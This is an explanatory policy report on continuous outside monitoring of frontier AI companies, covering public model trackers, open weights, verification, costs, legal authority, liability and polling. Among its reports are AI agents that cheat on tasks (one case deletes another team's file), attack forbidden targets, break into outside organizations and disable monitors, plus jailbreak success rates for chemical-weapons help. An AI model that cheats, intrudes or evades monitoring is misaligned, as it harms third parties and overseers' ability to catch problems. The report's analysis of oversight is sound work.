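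In October 2026, a dispute arose over researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to judge because the evidence is usually confidential. A company sometimes has a good reason to dismiss a researcher, such as a leak of trade secrets, but it could give the same reason for dismissing a critic it wanted to punish. Even a justified dismissal may keep other employees quiet, because they can't tell that it was justified. An independent body could help if it had the power to examine both the dismissal and any safety concern the researcher had raised. Recording such concerns with that body before any dispute began would also help, because the company couldn't later deny having known about them.

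Whistleblower protection works less well in small teams. If only five people knew about a failed test, their managers could probably guess which of them reported it. Employees also can't report what they haven't seen, and they see a shrinking share of what happens inside AI companies as AI agents do more of the work.

### Testing released models in public

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and repeating the same tests on each new release can show whether models are improving. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on every new release and publish all the results. They keep the test questions private so that developers don't accidentally train on them. At launch the tracker had 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models.

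One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan repeats every version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. Deleting a large file that another team is still using counts as cheating.

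| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. Chance could explain some of the small differences near the top, but not the gap between top and bottom.

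A model that cheats on harmless tasks may also misbehave on more serious ones, as the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. But the two don't always go together. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors, while the closely related GPT-6.2 Astra cheats the least of any model on Gray Swan's tasks. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between the two versions, or the tests may measure different tendencies.

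Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.986^50) and 95% against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who fails with one trick may fail with similar ones but can also learn from the failure.

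A public tracker can't test a model before the company releases it publicly, so it would have missed the agents involved in OpenAI's incidents. Its results may also be too favorable if models recognize the tests. Its main advantage is that no company decides whether the test takes place. Gray Swan can therefore compare companies openly, which METR avoided doing in its report on agents inside four companies.

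### Downloadable models and companies abroad

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. This makes testing easier because researchers can examine the model's internal activity without asking permission, and the company can't secretly replace the copy they downloaded. FlashProve's creators used such a model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for their tests.

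But most other kinds of monitoring stop working. The developer has no logs of what people do with their copies and can't switch them off. Users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, which in effect creates a new model that nobody has tested. If it causes harm, there may be no company with a duty to report it. Compute monitoring doesn't help much, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. FlashProve can run Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, with only one chip and about 290 gigabytes of additional memory, even with the extra work of producing proofs. Outsiders therefore have to do their most careful checking before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can take them back afterward.

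Companies abroad are harder to monitor because a government can't force them to hand over records or let their staff speak. It can require them to meet its rules before they sell to its citizens, but this doesn't cover models they use only in their own countries. An employee in China who reported a safety problem to an American agency might face prosecution for revealing state secrets. The government is left with outside estimates of data centers and tests of released models, neither of which shows what a foreign company does with its unreleased models.

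### Verifying an international agreement

Countries that agreed to limit large training runs would want to know that nobody was doing one in secret. Chip counts are the natural starting point because they don't depend entirely on the other country's honesty, but they would have to be very accurate. A run of 10^26 operations could be completed in 100 days with 29,000 H100s, which is less than 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so losing track of 1.5% of them would leave enough compute unaccounted for to complete such a run.

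Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Technical proofs could eventually show that a data center was only answering customers' questions, without revealing its models to a rival country. FlashProve isn't ready for this, since it takes far too much computation to use on every answer and doesn't cover training. Until something better exists, inspectors would probably have to visit data centers and examine logs, much as Dean and Larsen want auditors to do.

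Incident reports and whistleblowers could supplement the inspections, though they would work badly in countries that punish people for speaking to foreigners. Public tests could show that a country had released a model above an agreed limit, but a country breaking the agreement would be more likely to keep the model secret.

Kaplan's disclosure makes verification harder. backslashN points to a proposed agreement called Plan A, under which countries would publish improvements in training methods because they would be monitoring every computer cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters could be dangerous too. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need.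 The strongest Claude models may well have taken more than 10^26 operations, and reproducing them with the latest methods might still take about that many.

Suppose the largest unmonitored cluster can do a hundredth of the computing that a frontier model needs. At the rates in the table of falling compute needs, it could train an equally capable model after between 13.5 months and about four years. An agreement might extend this time, because researchers with less compute for experiments would probably improve their methods more slowly. Inspectors would still have to look for ever smaller clusters. If compute needs fell sixteenfold in a year, the low end of MIRI's range, inspectors who began by searching for clusters of 29,000 chips would be searching for clusters of about 1,800 a year later.

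## What are the main arguments against continuous monitoring?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters every year and might eventually have to look almost everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that enforcing limits anyway would take increasingly harsh measures, and they think the danger is too uncertain to justify them.

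### Is the threat exaggerated?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganize their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the whole factory to benefit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two other sources of delay: developers have to wait for a product to fail in real conditions before they can learn from it, and people may not want to be test subjects.

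One argument against continuous monitoring is that most of the risk comes from how people use AI rather than from how companies develop it. If so, fast progress inside a company would be a poor reason to monitor it closely, because slow adoption would give everyone else time to adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Insurers can price car policies using the accident records of many similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid using beliefs that reasonable people reject to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by requiring licenses to build models.

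Some opponents of continuous monitoring would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to keep working through a shock, because a policy that relies on a few closely controlled companies fails if one of them fails. Restricting access to dangerous biological materials helps whether or not a terrorist has used a chatbot. Helping software developers use AI to find their own security flaws protects them even if a model leaks.

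Resilience in this sense is compatible with a good deal of monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory incident reports, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal. They seem to object more to licensing than to giving outsiders more information.

One of their own examples is a good argument for monitoring. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Its poor performance became clear only in real use.

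The break-ins of summer 2026 are harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that they happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models. Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from an agent that escapes before release. Resilience did work in one case, where Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but Services Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI wrote to it. Resilience requires every possible victim to have good defenses, whereas someone monitoring OpenAI would have had to watch only one company.

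#### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

In a follow-up five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor denied that "normal" means harmless or predictable. They want institutions that can react quickly because many of AI's effects will be impossible to foresee.

In September 2026, Narayanan commented on a chart showing how far Anthropic had automated its own work. He saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Many companies still need programmers even though AI already writes nearly all of their code. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

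But he makes an exception for AI that builds its successors in a closed loop, without people. He considers this a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Nobody can tell from satellite photos or public tests whether people still make the important decisions in a company's research. An annual audit might not be enough either, because a company could remove the last human step a week after the auditor left. Regulating the target this leading skeptic prefers therefore seems to require something close to continuous external monitoring, at least of AI research.

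David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, is more dismissive. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job. Some developers doubt they are doing that job well enough. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki could be wrong, but he knows more than most people about the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

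*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction AI is heading from its speed and scale, which helps narrow the dispute. Someone who expects slow change can reasonably oppose powers that make sense only if a catastrophe is fairly likely, such as the power to stop a training run. Expecting slow change is a weaker reason to oppose gathering information, which would help show who is right about the speed.

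### What would it cost?

If the danger is uncertain, the price of guarding against it matters more. At the rate assumed earlier for supervisors, $500,000 a person, assigning 20 staff to each of five leading companies would cost

5 × 20 × $500,000 = $50 million a year

OpenAI alone could have paid the full annual cost of monitoring with 0.4% of its 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Even philanthropy could cover monitoring for a while, since METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months, which is more than a full year's cost.

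The next table adds two costs that could be larger than the monitors' pay, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors' pay | 100 people at $500,000 | $50 million |
| Company staff time | Each monitor takes up the time of one employee, who costs $1 million | $100 million |
| Delay | Five companies each release four models a week late and lose $25 million in sales each time | $500 million |

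A company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue sells about $250 million of services a week, so the last row assumes that a new model would raise sales by a tenth. On these numbers, delay makes up more than three-quarters of the $650 million total. If monitoring caused no delay, the total would fall to $150 million.

The table still leaves out secure offices, the computing needed for tests, legal disputes and the effect of hiring scarce experts away from companies' own safety teams. It also leaves out what customers lose while they wait for a new model, which could be a lot if the model is good at medical research. But some of the lost sales go to competitors, so they are not a loss to the country.

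Continuous monitoring might cause less delay than testing everything just before release, because a team that had followed a model's training could finish some of its work before the model was ready. Companies also accept longer delays when they think them worthwhile. Anthropic recently put off training its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

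### Would it help China?

A week's delay could also matter for national security. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower AI development, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reported that he did not want to cede America's edge to China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI, wins." Trump accepted that there could be guardrails but didn't specify any.

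One serious argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most powerful models will come from companies that American officials can't inspect. Americans would then face much the same dangers with less information and control.

How much monitoring would shrink the lead depends on what it delays. Suppose American companies are L months ahead, and monitoring holds back releases by d months and slows research by a fraction s. If Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead after t months is about

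L − d − s × t

A release delay reduces the lead only once, because the company keeps working on its next model while it waits. Slower research reduces it further every month. With a six-month lead, a two-week release delay and research that is 5% slower, the lead after a year would be 6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 4.9 months. If monitoring delayed releases without slowing research, the lead would be 5.5 months. It might shrink less, since Chinese developers can learn from American models only after seeing them.

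Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, shares part of Trump's concern. He opposes a pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Those controls may well protect the American lead more than light monitoring would reduce it. He also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be of little use if American officials didn't know about incidents at American companies.

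The rivalry with China is real, and a heavy-handed supervisor could slow American companies considerably, so *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) goes too far in calling the China argument a "canard." But Trump was mainly rejecting a slowdown, and evaluators who only read logs and publish reports slow research very little. China has also been developing its own rules for AI, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Monitoring could even help preserve the American lead if outsiders found a security hole through which someone could steal a model.

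The objection is stronger against monitors who can order a company to stop. The lost time is worth it if they stop only dangerous projects, but if they often stop safe ones, the lead shrinks with no gain in safety. Monitors with this power therefore need to judge danger accurately as well as watch closely.

### Would it protect the biggest companies?

One argument against continuous monitoring is that incumbents could use the rules to keep out rivals. When Amodei proposed a frontier AI law in November that included embedded evaluators, Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture," VandeHei and Allen reported. He argued that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the many companies adapting small models for business customers can't.

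The cost example supports his argument if every company has to follow the same rules. Monitoring in that example costs each company $10 million a year. That would have been less than 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but it is 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in annual sales.

Some critics on the left have a related worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei's moral concerns and business interests can't be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Sacks has his own interests too, since venture capitalists like him make money from start-ups. Asking who would bear the cost of a rule is more useful than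 asking who proposed it.

A law can exempt small companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, suggests that regulators might have permanent offices at the leading developers, but recommends lighter rules for the vast majority of AI systems. If monitoring applied only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on compute, $10 million would be less than 1% of that spending. Another remedy is to charge companies in proportion to their size, as with banks' compulsory fees. The start-up could then pay a few thousand dollars, or nothing.

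Exempting small companies answers Sacks's point about fixed costs but leaves their models unwatched. Safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Covering these companies, however, would bring back the burden that Sacks describes. For small developers that release downloadable models, careful testing before release is probably a better use of money than permanent evaluators.

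Even with a good exemption, monitoring could still protect incumbents. A fast-growing company would suddenly face new duties when it crossed the threshold, just as it began to compete with the leaders. The leaders would already know the supervisors, have staff to deal with them and probably have helped to write the standards. Phasing in the duties over a year or two would reduce that advantage.

### Could outsiders leak secrets?

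Every outsider with access to an unreleased model or an unpublished training method is another person a thief could bribe, trick or hack. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that evaluators are targets, though not that they are especially careless. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but at the time it had much less access to companies' secrets than its team at Anthropic has now.

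External evaluators are few compared with the employees who already have access. If 1,000 people at a company can see a piece of research, six evaluators increase that number by 0.6% and a team of 20 increases it by 2%. The risk of a leak could rise by more than that if the evaluators' own systems are less secure than the company's. Doing all the work on company equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, removes much of that added risk.

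A less obvious risk is that evaluators who work for several competitors could accidentally leak secrets between them. METR has people examining both Anthropic and OpenAI. A METR researcher who learns at Anthropic that a certain training method works well could give this away months later by asking someone at OpenAI a question. Separate teams would reduce the risk but make it harder to compare the companies, which is one of the best ways to notice that a company is doing badly.

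The law protects trade secrets more strongly when the outsider is a government official. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, whereas a private evaluator's duty of confidentiality comes mainly from a contract. Even so, governments have had serious leaks of their own.

#### Testing without seeing the model

Some tests can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. One design uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read:

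1. The company loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the evaluator loads an encrypted set of test questions.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides check.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that the two sides agreed on, such as a score.

The company never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to answer them. The evaluator never gets a copy of the model. This arrangement works well for a fixed test that the evaluator wants to repeat on every checkpoint.

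An enclave works badly for the work evaluators go inside companies to do. Evaluators can't use it to interview an engineer, and if they receive only a score, they can't notice something odd in a transcript. For open-ended work, they have to see sensitive material. Companies can have them read it on monitored computers that don't allow copying, and can keep a few secrets, such as the weights, off those computers. Evaluators don't need the weights to search logs for an agent that disabled a monitor.

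### Could monitoring make people careless?

A report of low risk can do harm if readers take it as proof of safety. Customers may then give an AI agent more access, and lawmakers may decide that someone is already dealing with the problem. Karpf makes a similar criticism of Amodei's comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors make a difference because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR has no such backing, so the comparison suggests protection that doesn't exist.

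Monitoring could even leave people worse off than before. Suppose it prevents a fraction c of the harm from AI agents, but the reassurance leads people to use agents k times as much in risky settings. Total harm then changes by a factor of

(1 − c) × k

This is below 1 only if k is less than 1/(1 − c). For a monitor that prevents 30% of the harm, the limit is about 1.43. If reassured customers doubled their risky use, harm would rise by 40% even with the monitor working. The extra use would also have benefits, so the outcome wouldn't necessarily be bad, but most people don't expect a safety measure to increase harm.

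Like tests before release, continuous monitoring can create false assurance, in its case because people may misread a monitor's silence. In most weeks monitors have nothing alarming to announce, and the public can't tell whether they found nothing, lost their access, are still arguing about redactions or were looking in the wrong place. People who know that somebody is always watching will probably assume that the monitors found nothing.

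Monitors can reduce this problem by publishing on a fixed schedule, even when they have found nothing. A monthly statement could list which systems they examined, what the company refused to show them and how likely their methods were to catch a serious fault. METR already does some of this in its reviews. But headlines often omit such details, so a short, plain warning would help more than a long section on methods.

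Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, concludes more broadly that society shouldn't let the AI industry police itself. This is a good reason to give monitors legal power, but not to go without monitors in the meantime. If nobody outside the companies had looked, an administration or Congress that wanted to pass a law would know much less about what to put in it.

### Can American law force companies to let inspectors in?

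In the United States, the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, which limits the government's power to monitor AI companies. Anthropic's agreement with METR raises no difficulty because Anthropic consented, but a law that let officials enter an AI company whenever they liked would be harder to defend in court.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a law that allowed safety inspectors to search workplaces without a warrant. An electrical and plumbing business in Idaho had turned an inspector away. The Court sided with the business, but it also made inspection warrants fairly easy to get. An agency can get one by showing a judge that it chose the business under a neutral general plan, even if it has no evidence that the business has broken the law.

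The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can't expect much privacy from the government. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard in Brooklyn, it set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
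3. The law makes up for the missing warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

AI companies might not qualify as closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which concerned hotels' guest records, the Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Lower courts have added a few others, such as commercial trucking. The government could argue that frontier AI poses a greater risk to the public than junkyards do. The company could reply that the exception grew out of a history of close regulation, which the AI industry almost entirely lacks.

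The third condition in *Burger* would be a problem even if AI qualified, because the Court wants a law to limit inspectors' discretion. Bennett and Wills value supervision because supervisors can follow up on whatever looks suspicious. Unannounced, open-ended searches give supervisors that freedom, but the same freedom makes the searches legally risky.

Several legal routes avoid the problem, at least in part. Congress could make companies report regularly on their training runs and incidents. The Supreme Court upheld reporting duties for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), so the steady flow of information that continuous monitoring needs is probably easier to require than surprise visits. An agency can also subpoena particular documents, and the company may challenge the subpoena in court before complying. In *Patel*, the Court accepted that officers who suspect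 tampering can guard records until a hearing. For an AI company, this could mean an order to preserve logs while a judge considers the request.

Congress could also make inspection a condition of a license, as it does for nuclear plants. Courts limit which rights the government can make a company give up in exchange for a license, but a condition closely connected to safety would have a good chance of being upheld. The informal pressure that Leicht would settle for could backfire. If the White House pushed a company into admitting private evaluators who worked on the government's behalf, the company might later argue that it never truly consented and that the evaluators' visits were government searches.

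In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets and then publishes them. This makes it easier to require companies to show secrets to a supervisor than to publish them.

None of these cases concerned AI, and a new case could change the rules. The current rules seem to permit most of what continuous monitoring requires, provided that companies can go to a judge first. Waiting a few days for the judge would rarely matter when inspectors are studying a company's safety practices. If an AI agent were attacking someone's network, the government would need emergency powers anyway.

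### Would liability, insurance or disclosure work better?

Critics of monitoring often prefer another policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from faulty products, instead of having the government approve models. Insurance and public disclosure are other options, but all three policies need information that outsiders often lack.

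| Policy | Who puts pressure on the company | When | What outsiders need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims and courts | After harm | Whose model caused the harm, and how |
| Insurance | Insurers | Before harm, through prices and conditions | How often failures happen, what they cost and how good the safeguards are |
| Public disclosure | Customers, investors, journalists and lawmakers | After the company publishes | Whether the information is true and complete |

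#### Liability

Liability leaves decisions to the company, which usually knows its own technology best. No inspector has to approve anything, and a company that causes no harm pays nothing. The European Union will apply a strict form of liability to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the rules wouldn't have helped a company like Hugging Face.

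Victims first have to find out whom to sue. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but didn't know whose it was until it exchanged information with OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention uncertainty about causes as a weakness of liability, and they warn that fear of lawsuits could discourage useful technology.

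Very large harms are a further problem because a company can't pay more than it owns. Let H be the harm, A the company's assets and c the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and win. When H is larger than A, the share of the harm that the company expects to pay is

c × A / H

If a company with $100 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster and had an even chance of losing in court, it would expect to pay $50 billion, or 5% of the damage. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay a release, this share determines whether it waits. Monitoring can raise the share by preserving evidence that makes the company more likely to lose, but it can't increase the amount the company is able to pay.

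#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would help with harms that are too large for one company to pay for. The United States requires nuclear plants to carry private insurance and to share any accident costs above what it covers. An insurer that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them and refuse to cover the worst.

Insurers would struggle to price AI disasters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, nobody has a long record of similar ones. They could price common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, much sooner. To price rare catastrophes, they would have to judge a company's safeguards directly, and they would need logs, test results and access to staff to do that well.

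Insurance could therefore turn into continuous external monitoring by people who work for insurers. This has some appeal, because insurers lose money if they miss a danger, while a supervisor usually keeps the same salary. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers. If the policy had a limit of $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $200 billion. It would also have little reason to warn the public about what it found.

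#### Public disclosure

Disclosure costs less than the other two and works sooner than a lawsuit. It also lets people with different worries examine the same facts. But readers can't tell from a risk report whether the company left something out, and investors may reward a company for sounding safe even if it isn't.

Free speech law may limit how much disclosure a state can demand. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with content such as hate speech. A requirement to disclose a dated list of break-ins by AI agents would probably be easier to defend, since the list would contain facts rather than opinions on a controversial subject.

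The main weakness of disclosure, that a company can leave incidents out, is also fairly easy to fix. If a company published a list of incidents every month, an outsider with access to its raw logs could check a random sample of them for incidents missing from the list. The company would need to give only a few people access, and they would not have to approve its models or delay its releases.

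## Does the public see AI as a threat and want outside checks?

A monthly list of incidents reassures only people who believe it, and most Americans have little trust in AI companies' leaders. In a national poll in September 2026, 74% of adults said they had not so much trust in these leaders or none at all. Polls that autumn also found widespread fear of AI and strong support for independent safety standards. These polls are better evidence of whose assurances people will accept than of how dangerous AI is.

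### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). By that month, AI agents had broken into several outside organizations, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development.

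It is easy to say yes to a question about what AI could potentially do, since even someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% could honestly be somewhat concerned. Public First, polling for Politico, asked people how large the risk was. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. So 37% saw at least a significant risk, about half of Quinnipiac's 73%.

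Quinnipiac also found that 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, and 9% were against. In an earlier Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. Support falls when the alternative sounds more attractive. In August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

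The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in the same week as Quinnipiac. They used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than a panel of volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right.

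In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling group, but 61% of Republicans also wanted more regulation, as did 62% of people who use AI frequently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

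How many people want to stop depends on the choices the pollster offers.

| Pollster | Dates in September 2026 | Sample and margin of error | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 adults, ±2.2 points | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Four options, including stopping until someone can evaluate safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
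| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

Nearly half of people chose a pause when the only alternative was to keep going, but fewer than a third wanted to stop when they could also choose to slow down. Either figure could give a false impression if quoted without the options people were offered.

### Which dangers worry people

People who fear AI fear different things, and continuous external monitoring would help with only some of them. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

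This gap is too large to be chance. For two answers to the same question, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the size of the sample. Quinnipiac's overall margin of 3.5 points is what a simple random sample of about 784 people would give, probably because adjusting a sample to match the population costs some precision. With n = 784, the margin on the difference is about 6.3 points, so the true gap is probably between 13 and 25 points.

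More people rank misuse of AI as the top danger than rank escaped AI agents first. Evaluators who search a company's logs for escaped agents are working on the second danger. For misuse, it is more useful to measure how easily people can talk a released model into helping with a weapon, and to watch for new ways of doing so. The two dangers overlap when someone steals a model, because a thief could remove its safeguards.

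Jobs are a separate worry, and monitoring would do little to protect them. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. An evaluator inside an AI company might be able to warn him, but a truck that drives itself safely would pass every safety test and still replace him. Monitoring would also do little for the 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents who would oppose a new data center in their community.

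Navigator Research gave people a list of possible harms, and majorities were concerned about each one. Asked to pick the two that concerned them most, 44% chose safety and security, 35% chose the economy, and 35% chose effects on society such as fake content and students failing to learn. The safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so some of that 44% may have been thinking mainly of scams.

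### Whom people trust to check the companies

Navigator also asked people to pick up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI:

- independent experts outside the government and the AI industry: 48%
- a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- an international organization, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
- none of those listed: 17%

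Independent experts came first by a wide margin, though fewer than half of people chose them even with three choices each.

Here too, the answers depend on the options offered. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share who picked a federal agency from Navigator's list. Many people who would accept an agency apparently trust someone else more, and the word "bipartisan" may also have raised support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that international scientific organizations were among the public's top choices to decide how such AI develops, ahead of AI companies. In Navigator's poll, an international organization was no more popular than the companies. This difference may be because people prefer scientists from many countries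 to the United Nations.

Distrust of business goes well beyond AI companies' leaders. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). But the government isn't an obvious alternative. In March, before the summer's break-ins, 74% thought it was not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll wanted a careful approach, but there was little agreement about who should regulate.

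These respondents favored outsiders over companies, but they wouldn't necessarily favor the outsiders who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who chose "independent experts" may have imagined university scientists with no ties to the industry. They might feel differently about evaluators the company invited, who have friends on its staff and could lose their access at any time. A pollster would have to describe such an arrangement to find out.

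### Are Americans unusual?

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which draws on the company's AI Monitor survey of 32 countries. Most Americans thought AI's effect on society so far was mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. They were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain also tend to be more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere.

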